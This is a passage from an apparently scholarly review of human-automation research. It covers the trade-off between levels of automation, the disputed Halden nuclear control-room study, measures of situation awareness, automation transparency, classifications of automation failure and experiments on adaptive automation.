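Tau is the same whether performance falls only at the highest level of automation, leaving the middle level safe, or has already fallen by the middle level. The two sides disagree about which of these happens. An experiment in which the middle level was better than both manual work and high automation would not count in favour of intermediate levels either, because it would enter the average as a zero, the same as an experiment that found no effect.

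In the navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, tau for failure performance is −0.837, which several different patterns of results could produce. Five levels make ten pairs. If three levels tie, three pairs are tied, and if performance is worse at the higher level of automation in each of the other seven, tau is −7 / √(10 × 7) = −0.837. The tied levels could be the three in the middle, with manual work better than all of them and full automation worse. But tau would be the same if the three lowest levels tied, or the three highest.

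Manzey and colleagues write that performance fell most among people who approved the system's decisions in that experiment. No other level can then have been significantly worse than approving, so neither the three middle levels nor the three lowest can have tied. If the paper ranked the levels on the same measure, the three highest (approving, vetoing and full automation) must have tied. Decision support, where the person still decides, would then fall between these and manual work. It would be the only one of the three intermediate levels that was safer than full automation, which is more useful for a designer to know than a downward trend.

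Other experiments in the pool suggest that some intermediate levels of automation, such as the two simpler aids in the space capsule experiment, reduce operators' situation awareness very little.

Wickens describes another example, an experiment in which people moved a simulated robotic arm past hazards. They controlled it by hand, steered along an orange guidance line, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After people had practiced for hours with automation that worked perfectly, the system received the wrong coordinates on the seventh trial. The line now led into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed. People using the autopilot had performed best until the failure, when they performed worst. Steering along the guidance line also worked better than manual control, and Wickens reports that performance suffered only minimally when the line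 was wrong. Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, is describing something very close to a safe middle level of automation.

The paper's practical advice is also more favourable to intermediate levels than its conclusion about medium automation suggests. Where it matters that operators can take over, Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping them at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. That excludes full automation and many forms of supervision, but leaves many intermediate designs. They were right to reject "medium" as a general prescription, since it covers designs with very different effects. Whether a particular design is safe depends on how it compares with manual work and with the next level up, preferably measured in seconds or missed failures rather than ranks.

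### Whether lost awareness explains the trade-off

Seven of the pooled experiments measured both awareness and failure performance. In six of them, the more failure performance fell as automation increased, the more awareness fell, and the relationship was close. The exception, the experiment on sleep loss, had the largest trade-off in the table, with the best possible tau for routine performance and the worst possible for failure performance, but its tau for awareness was zero. In his 2021 slides, Wickens calls the link between automation and awareness weak and warns that it does not necessarily show that lost awareness causes the poorer performance.

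Other researchers have pooled studies of awareness and performance without regard to automation. Endsley's 2021 review, which compared ways of measuring awareness, found an average correlation of 0.46. But Bakdash and colleagues showed that the review had averaged only the positive results that were significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 results reported in detail in 38 of the review's 46 papers, the average fell to 0.29, and 222 of the results were below 0.46.

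The review had also counted a paper as evidence that awareness predicts performance if at least one of its results was significant, which is an easy test to pass. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study with 24 participants has a 41% chance of a significant result on one comparison. With three comparisons, which was typical of these papers, the chance of at least one is 79%.

Bakdash found an average of 0.26 in a larger meta-analysis covering ten ways of measuring awareness, which is close to the corrected figure. Yuan and colleagues reported a moderate association in the most recent pooling, based on 265 results.

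Yuan and colleagues also examined seven factors that might affect awareness, and the type of task had the strongest association with it. This could be one reason experiments on levels of automation disagree so much, since their tasks range from eliminating coloured boxes to keeping a space capsule supplied with oxygen.

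## Simulator studies with professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. When automation fails, professionals could cope better than students because of their experience, or worse because they are used to automation that works. Researchers can test this safely in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room or cockpit and models the plant or aircraft behind it.

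### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The most disputed of these studies comes from Halden in Norway, where the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs a simulated nuclear control room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported how eight crews of three licensed operators coped with a fault at four degrees of automation. The experiment dates from 2002, according to their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, and its designers had not planned it to test the routine-failure trade-off.

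In this experiment, a computer system helped nuclear operators follow their step-by-step procedures. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three versions of the system, each automating more of the procedure than the last.

Every scenario began with a periodic test of the plant's pressure relief system. For about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which operate the larger relief valves, and checked that each relief valve shut afterwards. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the plant was not in the state required for the next step. The crew could fix this by closing a block valve connected to the stuck relief valve.

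Then a second fault occurred, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump. The relief system activated again, and unless the crew quickly closed the block valve, the temperature would fall rapidly and the plant would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves once more. Each crew faced four variants of this scenario, each with a different stuck valve and a different second fault. The researchers assigned the variants to the degrees of automation at random.

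More automation made no significant difference to how fast the crews responded, how well they handled the task or how much workload they reported. Three other scores did change:

| Score | As automation increased | p | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Rose | 0.05 | 11% |
| Operators' ratings of how well they and the automation cooperated | Fell | under 0.01 | 41% |
| Operators' ratings of how easily they stayed in the loop | Fell | under 0.01 | 20% |

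Jamieson and Skraaning emphasise a different figure for awareness, an upward trend that accounts for 30% of the variance (p = 0.01). That figure comes from a narrower test of whether scores rise in a straight line from one version to the next. The 11% in the table is calculated from the slides' test statistic for whether the four versions differ at all. When that test is used for both measures, the effect on operators' complaints is stronger than the gain in awareness.

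The researchers appear, from the same statistics, to have analysed the 24 operators as individuals. But the three members of each crew saw the same events and talked to each other, so their scores were not independent. All three effects are therefore probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

### Measuring awareness after the event

The finding that awareness rose contradicts the trade-off most directly and has drawn the strongest criticism. The researchers measured awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important), and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with process experts.

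In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that operators can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Freeze probes such as SAGAT test whether operators know the current state of the valve. Endsley added in 2024 that people who answer at the end benefit from hindsight. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, also doubted that the questionnaire captured what operators knew around the time of the failure, though he understood why the researchers had not wanted to interrupt a realistic scenario.

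Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve was a recurring problem and that experienced operators keep a running memory of these. They also explained that Halden researchers had earlier used eye movements to measure whether operators looked at the relevant displays. In two studies, this measure correlated moderately with a freeze probe. Scoring the eye movements by hand took too much work, so they designed the questionnaire to cover the same kind of information. They added that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control.

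These are good reasons for trying the questionnaire, but the correlations support the eye-tracking measure rather than the questionnaire that replaced it. A crew that took a long time to discover the open valve could still rate its importance perfectly afterwards. Wickens and colleagues also argued that the scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. This objection is weaker because the same operators used all four versions and brought the same knowledge to each.

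The study therefore gives little reason to think that automation made operators more aware when the valve stuck, though it doesn't show a loss of awareness either. A real gain would have a precedent, since some of the higher levels of automation improved students' understanding in Endsley and Kaber's box experiment.

### A fault in the plant or in the automation

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve that failed was part of the plant, and the procedure software worked as designed. They would have made the software unavailable or had it suggest a wrong step. Software that keeps working might well help a crew manage a fault in the plant, and more automation would then be an advantage.

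Endsley agreed with most of their criticisms but not with this one, because many real automation failures resemble the one at Halden. Still, the Halden study cannot refute the failure results in the 2014 meta-analysis, which came only from complete breakdowns of the automation. The study is useful to control room designers, who need to know how crews cope when software stops because the plant is not in the expected state.

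The study also did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged, so it could test only half of the trade-off. An earlier experiment in the same series, run in 2002 on a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, measured both routine and failure performance. Routine work became more efficient with automated procedures (p < 0.014), while failure performance, situation awareness and workload did not change significantly.

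If this result held up, automation would bring a benefit with no drawback, but the test statistics imply only six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. With so few people, even a serious drop in performance during automation failures could have gone unnoticed.

### Could eight crews have shown a difference?

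The same worry about sample size applies to the main study, in which eight crews used each version once. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to Wickens and colleagues, by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the larger dataset had a statistical power of 0.94, or a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The degree of automation still made no significant difference to response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). When Endsley repeated the complaint in 2024, she did not address this reanalysis.

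This answers much of the objection. There was probably enough power to detect a large effect, but not necessarily a smaller one, which could still matter in a nuclear plant. The crews also differed a lot. Some found the block valve, while others tried less useful remedies or never solved the problem, and this variation makes a modest effect of automation harder to detect.

Loft suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour "no effect" over "some effect". Jamieson and Skraaning were wary because the result depends on how plausible each hypothesis seemed beforehand. A plain estimate of how many seconds each extra degree of automation might have delayed operators, with its margin of error, would also help designers.

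Some of Endsley's other points are weaker. She inferred from overlapping confidence intervals that the awareness scores might not really differ, but that inference is unreliable when the same people take part in every condition. She also wrote that the operators had no competing tasks, but they had to monitor the plant and deal with several problems at once.

Her point about surprise is stronger, because after the first scenario a crew had good reason to expect another fault. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order, which prevents practice from systematically favouring one version but cannot make the second, third and fourth faults unexpected. If more automation mainly harms people's response to the first failure in months, this experiment had only eight chances to detect it, spread over four versions.

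### What the operators reported

Wickens and colleagues thought the researchers had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which got worse as automation increased. The questions about being out of the loop covered difficulties in carrying out the procedure. Loft agreed that the ratings mattered. Skilled operators manage their workload by postponing or simplifying tasks, so they may sense they are near their limit before their performance suffers.

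Jamieson and Skraaning responded that the operators might have disliked unfamiliar software, and that the trade-off concerns performance rather than opinions. Both explanations fit the data. The ratings are a good reason to investigate the more automated versions before installing them, but they are not evidence that crews handled the valve worse. It would be inconsistent to distrust operators' ratings of their own awareness but treat these ratings as decisive.

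A later Halden experiment, run in 2009, looked more directly for out-of-the-loop episodes. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of what was happening. The researchers combined these button presses with awareness scores, task performance, recordings and interviews, and identified 17 probable episodes and 127 cases in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts had examined the 17 episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that they did not show the expected decline in performance. The search was exploratory, and every crew worked with high automation, so the experiment cannot show how often the same crews would have lost track at a lower level.

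The Halden study still supports a limited conclusion, that automating more of a procedure did not greatly impair experienced crews' handling of a plant fault, at least when they were prepared for trouble. This is enough to reject the assumption that every increase in automation causes a large loss in every control room.

### Controllers and pilots

Jamieson and Skraaning argued that other experiments with professionals support the same conclusion. Two of these were too small to support much of a conclusion. Gloria Calhoun and colleagues tested six military staff in 2009 on a drone-routing task outside their expertise, and Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell had three military participants at each level of automation in 2007. According to Endsley, both experiments showed worse performance with high automation under difficult conditions, which is consistent with the trade-off, but neither result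 was statistically significant (p = 0.16 and p = 0.07).

In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. Endsley reports that when the aid worked, the controllers did better with it than without it (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). The unreliable condition always came last, so practice should have helped the controllers there, and the true harm may have been larger than measured. The experiment compared an aid with no aid, so it provides little evidence about which kind of aid is best. The results suggest that experience may not protect controllers from relying on a tool that searches for conflicts on their behalf.

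The strongest evidence that more automation can harm professionals' performance comes from Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, in which commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator performed worse with wrong advice than with no aid. Jamieson and Skraaning include the experiment in their table of studies from complex work settings, where it has the highest possible score for routine performance. Its entry for failure performance is blank because wrong advice is not a complete breakdown, so the table does not show this harm.

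Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler (2014) studied what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator at two levels of automation, and the experimenters asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The share of thoughts about the task at hand fell from 50% at the lower level to 27% at the higher level, while the share about the rest of the flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%.

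That leaves roughly a fifth of their thoughts unrelated to the flight at either level. Such thoughts depended more on how well the flight was going than on the level of automation, making up 21% when it was going to plan and 7% when it was not. The pilots at the higher level were thus no more distracted overall, but they were thinking about something other than the control task. This could help them foresee a problem with the route but make them less likely to notice that the autopilot had changed mode. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers*, describe how working with automation sometimes strained pilots' attention, often because the automation itself distracted them.

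### Transparency as an alternative to changing the level

Endsley offered another possible explanation for the Halden result. The procedure display may have shown so clearly what the software was doing that more automation did no harm. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that Endsley could not defend a model that predicts the same trade-off everywhere by citing a factor outside it. If Endsley is right, the two sides are closer than they sound, because the degree of automation alone would not be enough to predict how operators will cope.

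Transparency here means how far a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers in some other fields use the word in the opposite sense. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish "seeing into" automation from "seeing through" it. Someone operating a robot arm remotely may want to see through the technology, so that they seem to be handling the object directly. Automation that is transparent in this second sense may hide the information a supervisor needs.

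Halden researchers have tested the effect of showing nuclear operators what a plant's automatic devices are doing. A plant contains many small devices that start pumps, regulate temperatures or block unsafe actions by operators, and operators may not notice when one is affecting the process. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that showing the influence of these devices could be a powerful way to offset the harm from hidden automation. They advised caution in extending this to automated agents, meaning software that takes on a larger role and works more like a colleague. Showing that a controller is holding a valve half open is easier than explaining why an agent has chosen one plan over another.

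Most experiments on agents follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army in 2014. At the first level of transparency, a display shows the agent's goals and actions. The second level adds the agent's reasons, and the third adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the model and found that more transparency sometimes improved task performance and trust but mostly had no significant effect on workload. Awareness improved slightly in one experiment and did not improve in another.

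The results are hard to interpret partly because designers put different information on displays that supposedly had the same level of transparency. When a display doesn't improve performance, it may be because transparency doesn't help or only because that display was poor. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies statistically in 2023 and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

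Newer results are somewhat more encouraging. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used advice about controlling uncrewed vehicles more accurately when the system was more transparent. Letting them choose how much information to see worked no better than a fixed setting. Loft, one of the researchers, also cites reviews from 2020 to 2024 as evidence that transparency can improve awareness and recovery from automation failures.

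Transparency may help in these experiments because of the kind of failure they involve. The advice usually goes wrong because the software did not take into account a change in something such as the weather, a vehicle's fuel reserve or the commander's intentions. If the display shows that a plan assumes a full tank, an operator who knows that the tank is half empty can see the mistake. The same display would not help an operator who has to fly the vehicle by hand after the software crashes, because it does little to make up for lost skill. An intermediate level of automation that keeps the operator practising might help with lost skill but do little about wrong advice.

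### Classifying automation failures

The argument over whether the right thing had failed at Halden led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a classification of failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They thought researchers had relied on too narrow an idea of failure, in which an automatic function suddenly stops for no apparent reason. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out the categories, which include these:

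| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation itself | It loses power or has a programming error |
| Systemic failure | The automation's connection with the rest of the system | A faulty sensor triggers the wrong action, or two automatic systems work against each other |
| Interaction breakdown | The way people and automation work together | The automation enters a mode that the operator cannot see |

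A fourth group covers mistakes by people and organisations, such as entering the wrong settings or giving operators too little training.

Systemic failures don't fit the usual definition of automation failure well, because every part of the automation may be working as designed. In the incident Norman discussed, the autopilot worked well, but it hid a growing fuel imbalance by continually correcting for it. Skraaning gives the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as another example, in which the automation followed its design but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. On this view, a stuck relief valve that stops the procedure software also counts as an automation failure.

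The classification matters for experiments on levels of automation because different failures place different demands on the operator. If automation simply stops, the operator will probably notice soon, and the hard part is doing the task by hand. Practice should help most here, which favours a level at which the operator still carries out actions. If a sensor feeds the automation false values, the operator first has to realise that a normal-looking display is wrong. Someone steering by hand from the same display may be misled just as badly. An experiment that uses only one of these failures could find a clear advantage for an intermediate level that would not appear with the other.

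Most researchers have not varied the failure in this way. In a 2024 review of driving research, Dina Kanaan and Birsen Donmez could classify the failures in 93 studies. Eighty-two involved interaction breakdowns, particularly unexpected or hidden mode changes, and only two involved systemic failures. This partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson, who had expected sudden losses of function to dominate, but it confirms that researchers keep testing a small selection of possible failures.

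Loft noted that laboratory failures, including those in his own experiments, are also artificial because they usually occur at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when it will fail. In aviation and defence, he has watched operators learn which conditions cause trouble and predict when they will need to step in. Professionals with this knowledge may do much better than students at the same level of automation, but they lose the advantage when automation fails in a way they have never seen.

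Endsley objected that the proposal mixes causes with effects, and that nobody has shown that people respond differently to its categories. Loft found that the categories overlap. A misleading recommendation, for instance, could be an elementary failure or an interaction breakdown. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues put forward a complementary classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024). In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Randall Mumaw argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, whether or not anything has failed.

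Skraaning and Jamieson wanted a checklist for designing experiments, and overlap is tolerable in one. Endsley's complaint about evidence is more serious, and they accept it. They have begun testing individual operators on a simulated small modular reactor, in scenarios where automation conceals a process failure or continues without detecting it. They want to find out whether such failures harm performance, then test ways of helping operators deal with them. IFE's programme for its May 2025 Halden meeting lists a presentation on the second experiment. To settle the dispute over levels, researchers would also need to run the same hidden failures at several degrees of automation, with enough crews to detect a modest difference and only one surprise failure per crew.

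## Experiments on automation that changes level during use

Most of the experiments so far kept the automation at one level until it failed. Automation can also change level while people work. An operator could leave a task to automation most of the time but do it by hand for short spells, which might restore awareness before it fades too far. Bainbridge suggested an early version of this idea, a short period of manual control in every shift. If it works, designers do not have to find a single intermediate level that is good enough all the time.

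Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, trace automation that changes level during use to cockpit systems that the US Air Force began developing in the early 1980s. A change of level can relieve an overloaded operator or give an underloaded one something to do. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. Giving work back to the operator matters most for the out-of-the-loop problem, but many experiments combine it with relieving overload.

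### What triggers a change

A system that changes its own level needs a rule for when to do it. Suppose that software watches an aircraft's engines while the pilot flies by hand, and that the designers want the pilot to take a turn at watching the engines. They could use any of these triggers:

- **Schedule.** The pilot watches the engines for ten minutes in every hour. This is simple and predictable, but the turn may come at a bad moment.
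- **Critical events.** The designers list important events in advance and program a response to each. If a hostile aircraft appears during the pilot's turn, for example, the software takes the engines back. This is relatively easy to build, but it ignores how busy the pilot actually is.
- **Measured performance.** The system keeps score of how many engine faults the pilot notices, and hands over the engines if the score falls too low.
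- **Physiological signals.** Sensors record heart rate, brain activity or eye movements. A program estimates the pilot's workload or attention from them, and the system changes level when the estimate crosses a threshold.
- **A model of the operator.** A program predicts the pilot's state from the tasks in progress or the time spent supervising. This needs no sensors, but it describes a typical pilot, who may differ from the one in the cockpit.

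Brian Hilburn and colleagues discuss all of these triggers except the schedule in Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme. They suggest combining triggers to offset their weaknesses.

The performance trigger has a problem when the operator's job is to catch the automation's mistakes. To score the pilot, the system has to detect the engine faults that the automation missed, and a system that could do this could simply sound an alarm. Researchers don't have this problem in experiments because they plan the faults themselves.

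Ideally, changes in the operator's situation awareness would trigger changes in the level of automation. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* describes an effort to develop a measure of controllers' awareness that could be used this way. But the best-tested measures require pausing the task to question the operator, which is impossible with real air traffic.

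### Who makes the change

Automation is called adaptive if the system changes its own level and adaptable if the operator changes it. Some designs fall in between, with the system either suggesting a change and waiting for approval or making the change unless the operator vetoes it. These are the options Sheridan and Verplank listed for dividing a decision, applied here to the choice of automation level.

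Delegation interfaces, the main example of adaptable automation, let an operator instruct a computer much as a manager instructs staff. Christopher Miller, who later criticised levels of automation, developed one called Playbook with several colleagues. The name comes from team sports, in which players rehearse a set of plays and the captain calls one by name.

An operator supervising several drones might call a play for watching a road and let the software choose the drones, routes and timing. Or the operator could pick the drones, rule out certain routes and let the software plan the rest. The operator therefore sets the level of automation with each instruction. If the active-processing argument is right, operators should remember the parts of a plan they worked out themselves. But detailed instructions take time, and the operator has to realise that a change is needed.

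Tired operators may not think to use automation when it would help them. In an experiment in Morrison's collection, William Harris and colleagues let people automate a tracking task, which involved keeping a moving marker on target, whenever they liked. Average use of the automation fell from 280 seconds in the first period to 168 in the second, although the drop could have been due to chance. The average error in a separate fuel-management task more than doubled, from 522 gallons to 1,178. In the second period, the people who managed the fuel worst seldom used the automation. They may have been too tired or too busy to consider it, which is a good reason to let the system at least offer help.

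### Ten minutes of manual work

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short return to manual work helps people catch automation failures. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. The automation sometimes missed an engine fault, and participants had to catch it.

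In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over watching the engines for ten minutes. People in a second group did so only if they had been missing too many faults. In a third group, the automation watched the engines throughout. All three groups caught few of the faults that the automation missed in the first 40 minutes. After the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of these faults than the third.

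Morrison's collection includes an experiment of the same design with 18 people who were not pilots. Before the manual spell, they caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. Afterwards, the two groups that had a manual spell caught about 62%, while the control group remained at roughly 30%. In a related experiment, people who monitored the engines without automation caught about 75%. The advantage of the groups that had a manual spell shrank over the following 40 minutes, but the improvement lasted longer in another group that had two spells. Experienced pilots caught more faults than the non-pilots to begin with, and they also improved after a manual spell.

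These are large gains in failure performance from ten minutes of work. Watching the engines by hand may have restored people's awareness of them, reminded people what a fault looks like, or broken the monotony, and detection rates cannot separate these explanations. The automation failed often enough for the researchers to calculate a detection rate for every ten minutes, so the results may not apply to a system that fails once a year.

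Both triggers worked equally well, but the experiment was a weak test of which is better. People in the performance-based group had a period of manual control only if they had caught fewer than 57% of the faults the automation missed. The average was about 35%, so most of them must have fallen below the cutoff and had nearly the same experience as the other group.

### When help and work arrive

Whether a change in the level of automation helps can depend on when it happens. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn showed this in an experiment with 24 pilots, published in the conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998). The pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight in which the tracking task was difficult, then easy, then difficult again, for 20 minutes each, roughly like take-off, cruise and landing.

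One group of eight pilots had an altitude hold during the difficult phases, so they had to track in only one direction, and monitored the engines manually for ten minutes in the easy phase. A second group had the altitude hold in the easy phase and monitored the engines manually in the difficult ones. The control group had neither the altitude hold nor the manual monitoring.

The pilots with well-timed changes did better than both other groups on all three tasks and reported less workload. They were much better at catching the engine automation's failures, even after their period of manual control had ended. The pilots with badly timed changes did no better than the control group. Manual work therefore does not restore people's ability to catch failures if they are too busy to pay attention to that work.

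The researchers could time the changes well because they had decided in advance when the flight would be difficult. A schedule might be enough for a predictable job, such as a routine flight. In an unpredictable job, the system would need one of the more complicated triggers, and a bad trigger could cancel the benefit.

### Whether the level or the schedule matters more

Designers who let the level of automation change during use still have to decide which level to switch to. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) tested both the level of automation and its schedule. Participants controlled a changing situation on a screen while also watching a gauge. They worked manually except during scheduled periods of automation, which took up 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Kaber and Endsley compared these schedules with fully manual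 work and with full automation throughout.

Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to report the same experiment in more detail. The 30 participants used five levels from the ten-level scale: batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation.

The level of automation affected awareness and performance in the main task more than the share of time under automation did, but the share of time had more effect on workload and on how well people watched the gauge. Performance in the main task was best with low-level automation. Awareness was best at intermediate levels, but this didn't improve performance or reduce workload. Awareness was also better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions, which resembles the earlier result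 with boxes.

This is evidence against using scheduled manual spells as a substitute for choosing a good level of automation. But it doesn't contradict the finding that ten minutes of manual work helps people catch failures. When automation was scheduled, Kaber and Endsley's participants always worked by hand at least 40% of the time, which may have been enough to keep them aware whatever the exact share. The people watching the engines had supervised the automation for 40 minutes without a break, so they had more awareness to recover.

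The level of automation and its schedule also interacted. People watched the gauge best when automation ran for longest, but low-level automation did not give its best performance at that setting. A designer therefore can't find the best level and the best schedule separately and assume that they will work well together. The experiment also doesn't show which combination is safest, because it compared awareness, workload and performance of the two tasks, but not recovery from an unexpected failure.

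### Operator control against computer control

Comparing adaptive with adaptable automation is difficult because people who control the switching may switch more or less often than the computer does. In two of the four 20-minute sessions in an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, people chose when to automate a tracking task for two minutes at a time. In the other two, the computer matched this timing by switching at the times another participant had chosen, with a warning shortly before each change.

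The preliminary results slightly favoured operator control. Switching made performance a little worse in both cases, but less so when people chose the moment themselves. The experiment fairly compares choosing a change with having it imposed, but it doesn't fairly test a good adaptive system, because the imposed changes suited somebody else's needs. The pilots with badly timed help had a similar problem.

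*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Nathan Bailey, Mark Scerbo and colleagues, reports contrasting evidence. Participants monitored a system, managed resources and did a tracking task that could be automatic or manual. In one experiment, electrical signals from participants' brains switched the tracking task between modes, and in another, participants switched it themselves. People with the brain-triggered system reported less workload and knew more about the gauge settings than people who switched modes themselves.

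Deciding when to switch is itself a task, which could explain the difference in workload. But because the two systems were tested in separate experiments, differences between the participants may also have contributed. Also, knowing a gauge setting involves only the perception part of situation awareness.

Researchers have worked on automation triggered by brain activity for decades. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, evaluated a system that used the beta, alpha and theta frequency bands during a tracking task. Such signals are difficult to turn into reliable decisions outside a controlled task. Smith and colleagues' sensor data did not predict whether people understood the situation, so a trigger based on those sensors could miss the kind of lost awareness that slowed people down in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

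### The US Army experiment

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, still considered physiological triggers technically infeasible because the signals are noisy and vary from person to person. They instead used a model that estimated workload for 192 combinations of tasks in progress. The system selected a task to automate when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, and a task to return to the operator when it fell below a lower one.

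Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, worked on four tasks at once in a simple desktop simulation. Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of handoff type (voluntary or forced) and display (detailed or plain). In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could not reverse it. The detailed display showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, while the plain one showed only the switches.

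The table gives the average results. The awareness scores come from a freeze probe and run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Plain display, forced | Plain display, voluntary | Detailed display, forced | Detailed display, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score, out of 100 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
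| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Voluntary handoffs clearly improved comprehension and performance on the radio task. They also slightly reduced perception, which the summary of the results omits. The comprehension gain may be smaller than it appears, because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated. Someone who had switched the automation on could easily remember that without understanding the rest of the situation any better.

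Vogl and colleagues interpret the reduced gaze time as a sign of trust. It could equally reflect complacency, since the automation performed the fuel task at only about 80% and checking it would often have been worthwhile. The experiment did not test how well aviators took over when the automation failed unexpectedly, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

The conclusions about the display are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues recommend the plain display by default because they say the detailed one increased workload, disrupted multitasking and weakened projection. But their averages show better projection with the detailed display and, after allowing for the way they reversed some scores, better multitasking too. Ratings on the workload questionnaire hardly differed. Either the table or the interpretation must contain an error. Until someone corrects it, the experiment supports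 voluntary handoffs but doesn't justify hiding what the automation is doing.

### What switching costs

An unexpected change in the level of automation can leave operators mistaken about which tasks are theirs. They may keep doing a task that the computer has taken over, or neglect one that it has just returned. The low comprehension scores after forced handoffs are consistent with this. A warning helps, but it also interrupts their work. Drivers face the same problem when a car hands control back to them, and they have much less time to respond.

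Operators can also be unsure who is responsible even when they know the automation is on. In another of the Navy studies, Jonathan Gluckman and colleagues had people share a dial-monitoring task with a computer. Sharing the task increased their workload because they had to notice each signal and then work out whether they or the computer should respond, whereas people doing the whole task only had to respond. A partial handover can therefore be more demanding than no handover, which is a problem for intermediate levels as well as for switching between levels.

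Managing the level of automation also takes effort. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn give the example of flight management computers, which often need extensive reprogramming just before landing, when pilots are busiest, but give them little to do during the cruise. An adaptive system could avoid this by doing the reprogramming itself, but it would surprise pilots more often. With a voluntary system, the operator has to consider every suggestion, so a trigger that suggests changes too often adds to the overload it was meant to relieve.

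A trigger can also react to the change it has just caused. Suppose a system takes over a tracking task when the pilot's workload rises above 7 and gives it back when workload falls below 5. Tracking contributes 4 to the workload and the pilot's other tasks contribute another 4, for a total of 8. The system therefore takes over the tracking, and workload falls to 4. Because this is below 5, the system gives the tracking back, workload returns to 8, and the cycle repeats.

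With a steady load from the other tasks, this cycle can occur only if the task adds more to workload than the gap between the thresholds. Here the task adds 4 and the gap is 2. A gap of more than 4 would prevent the cycle, but the pilot would have to be busier or more bored before the automation changed. Designers can also set a minimum time between changes, much as Hilburn and colleagues did by running the automation for two minutes at a time. Frequent changes seem worth avoiding, because performance in that experiment got worse as the number of switches rose.

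### A weak meta-analysis

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports pooled results from 35 studies of automation that changes level during use. Workload improved by 0.50 standard deviations, trust by 0.40, task performance by 0.35, and safety and failure handling by 0.30. These would be useful gains, especially in safety and failure handling, because more automation is supposed to make failures harder to handle.

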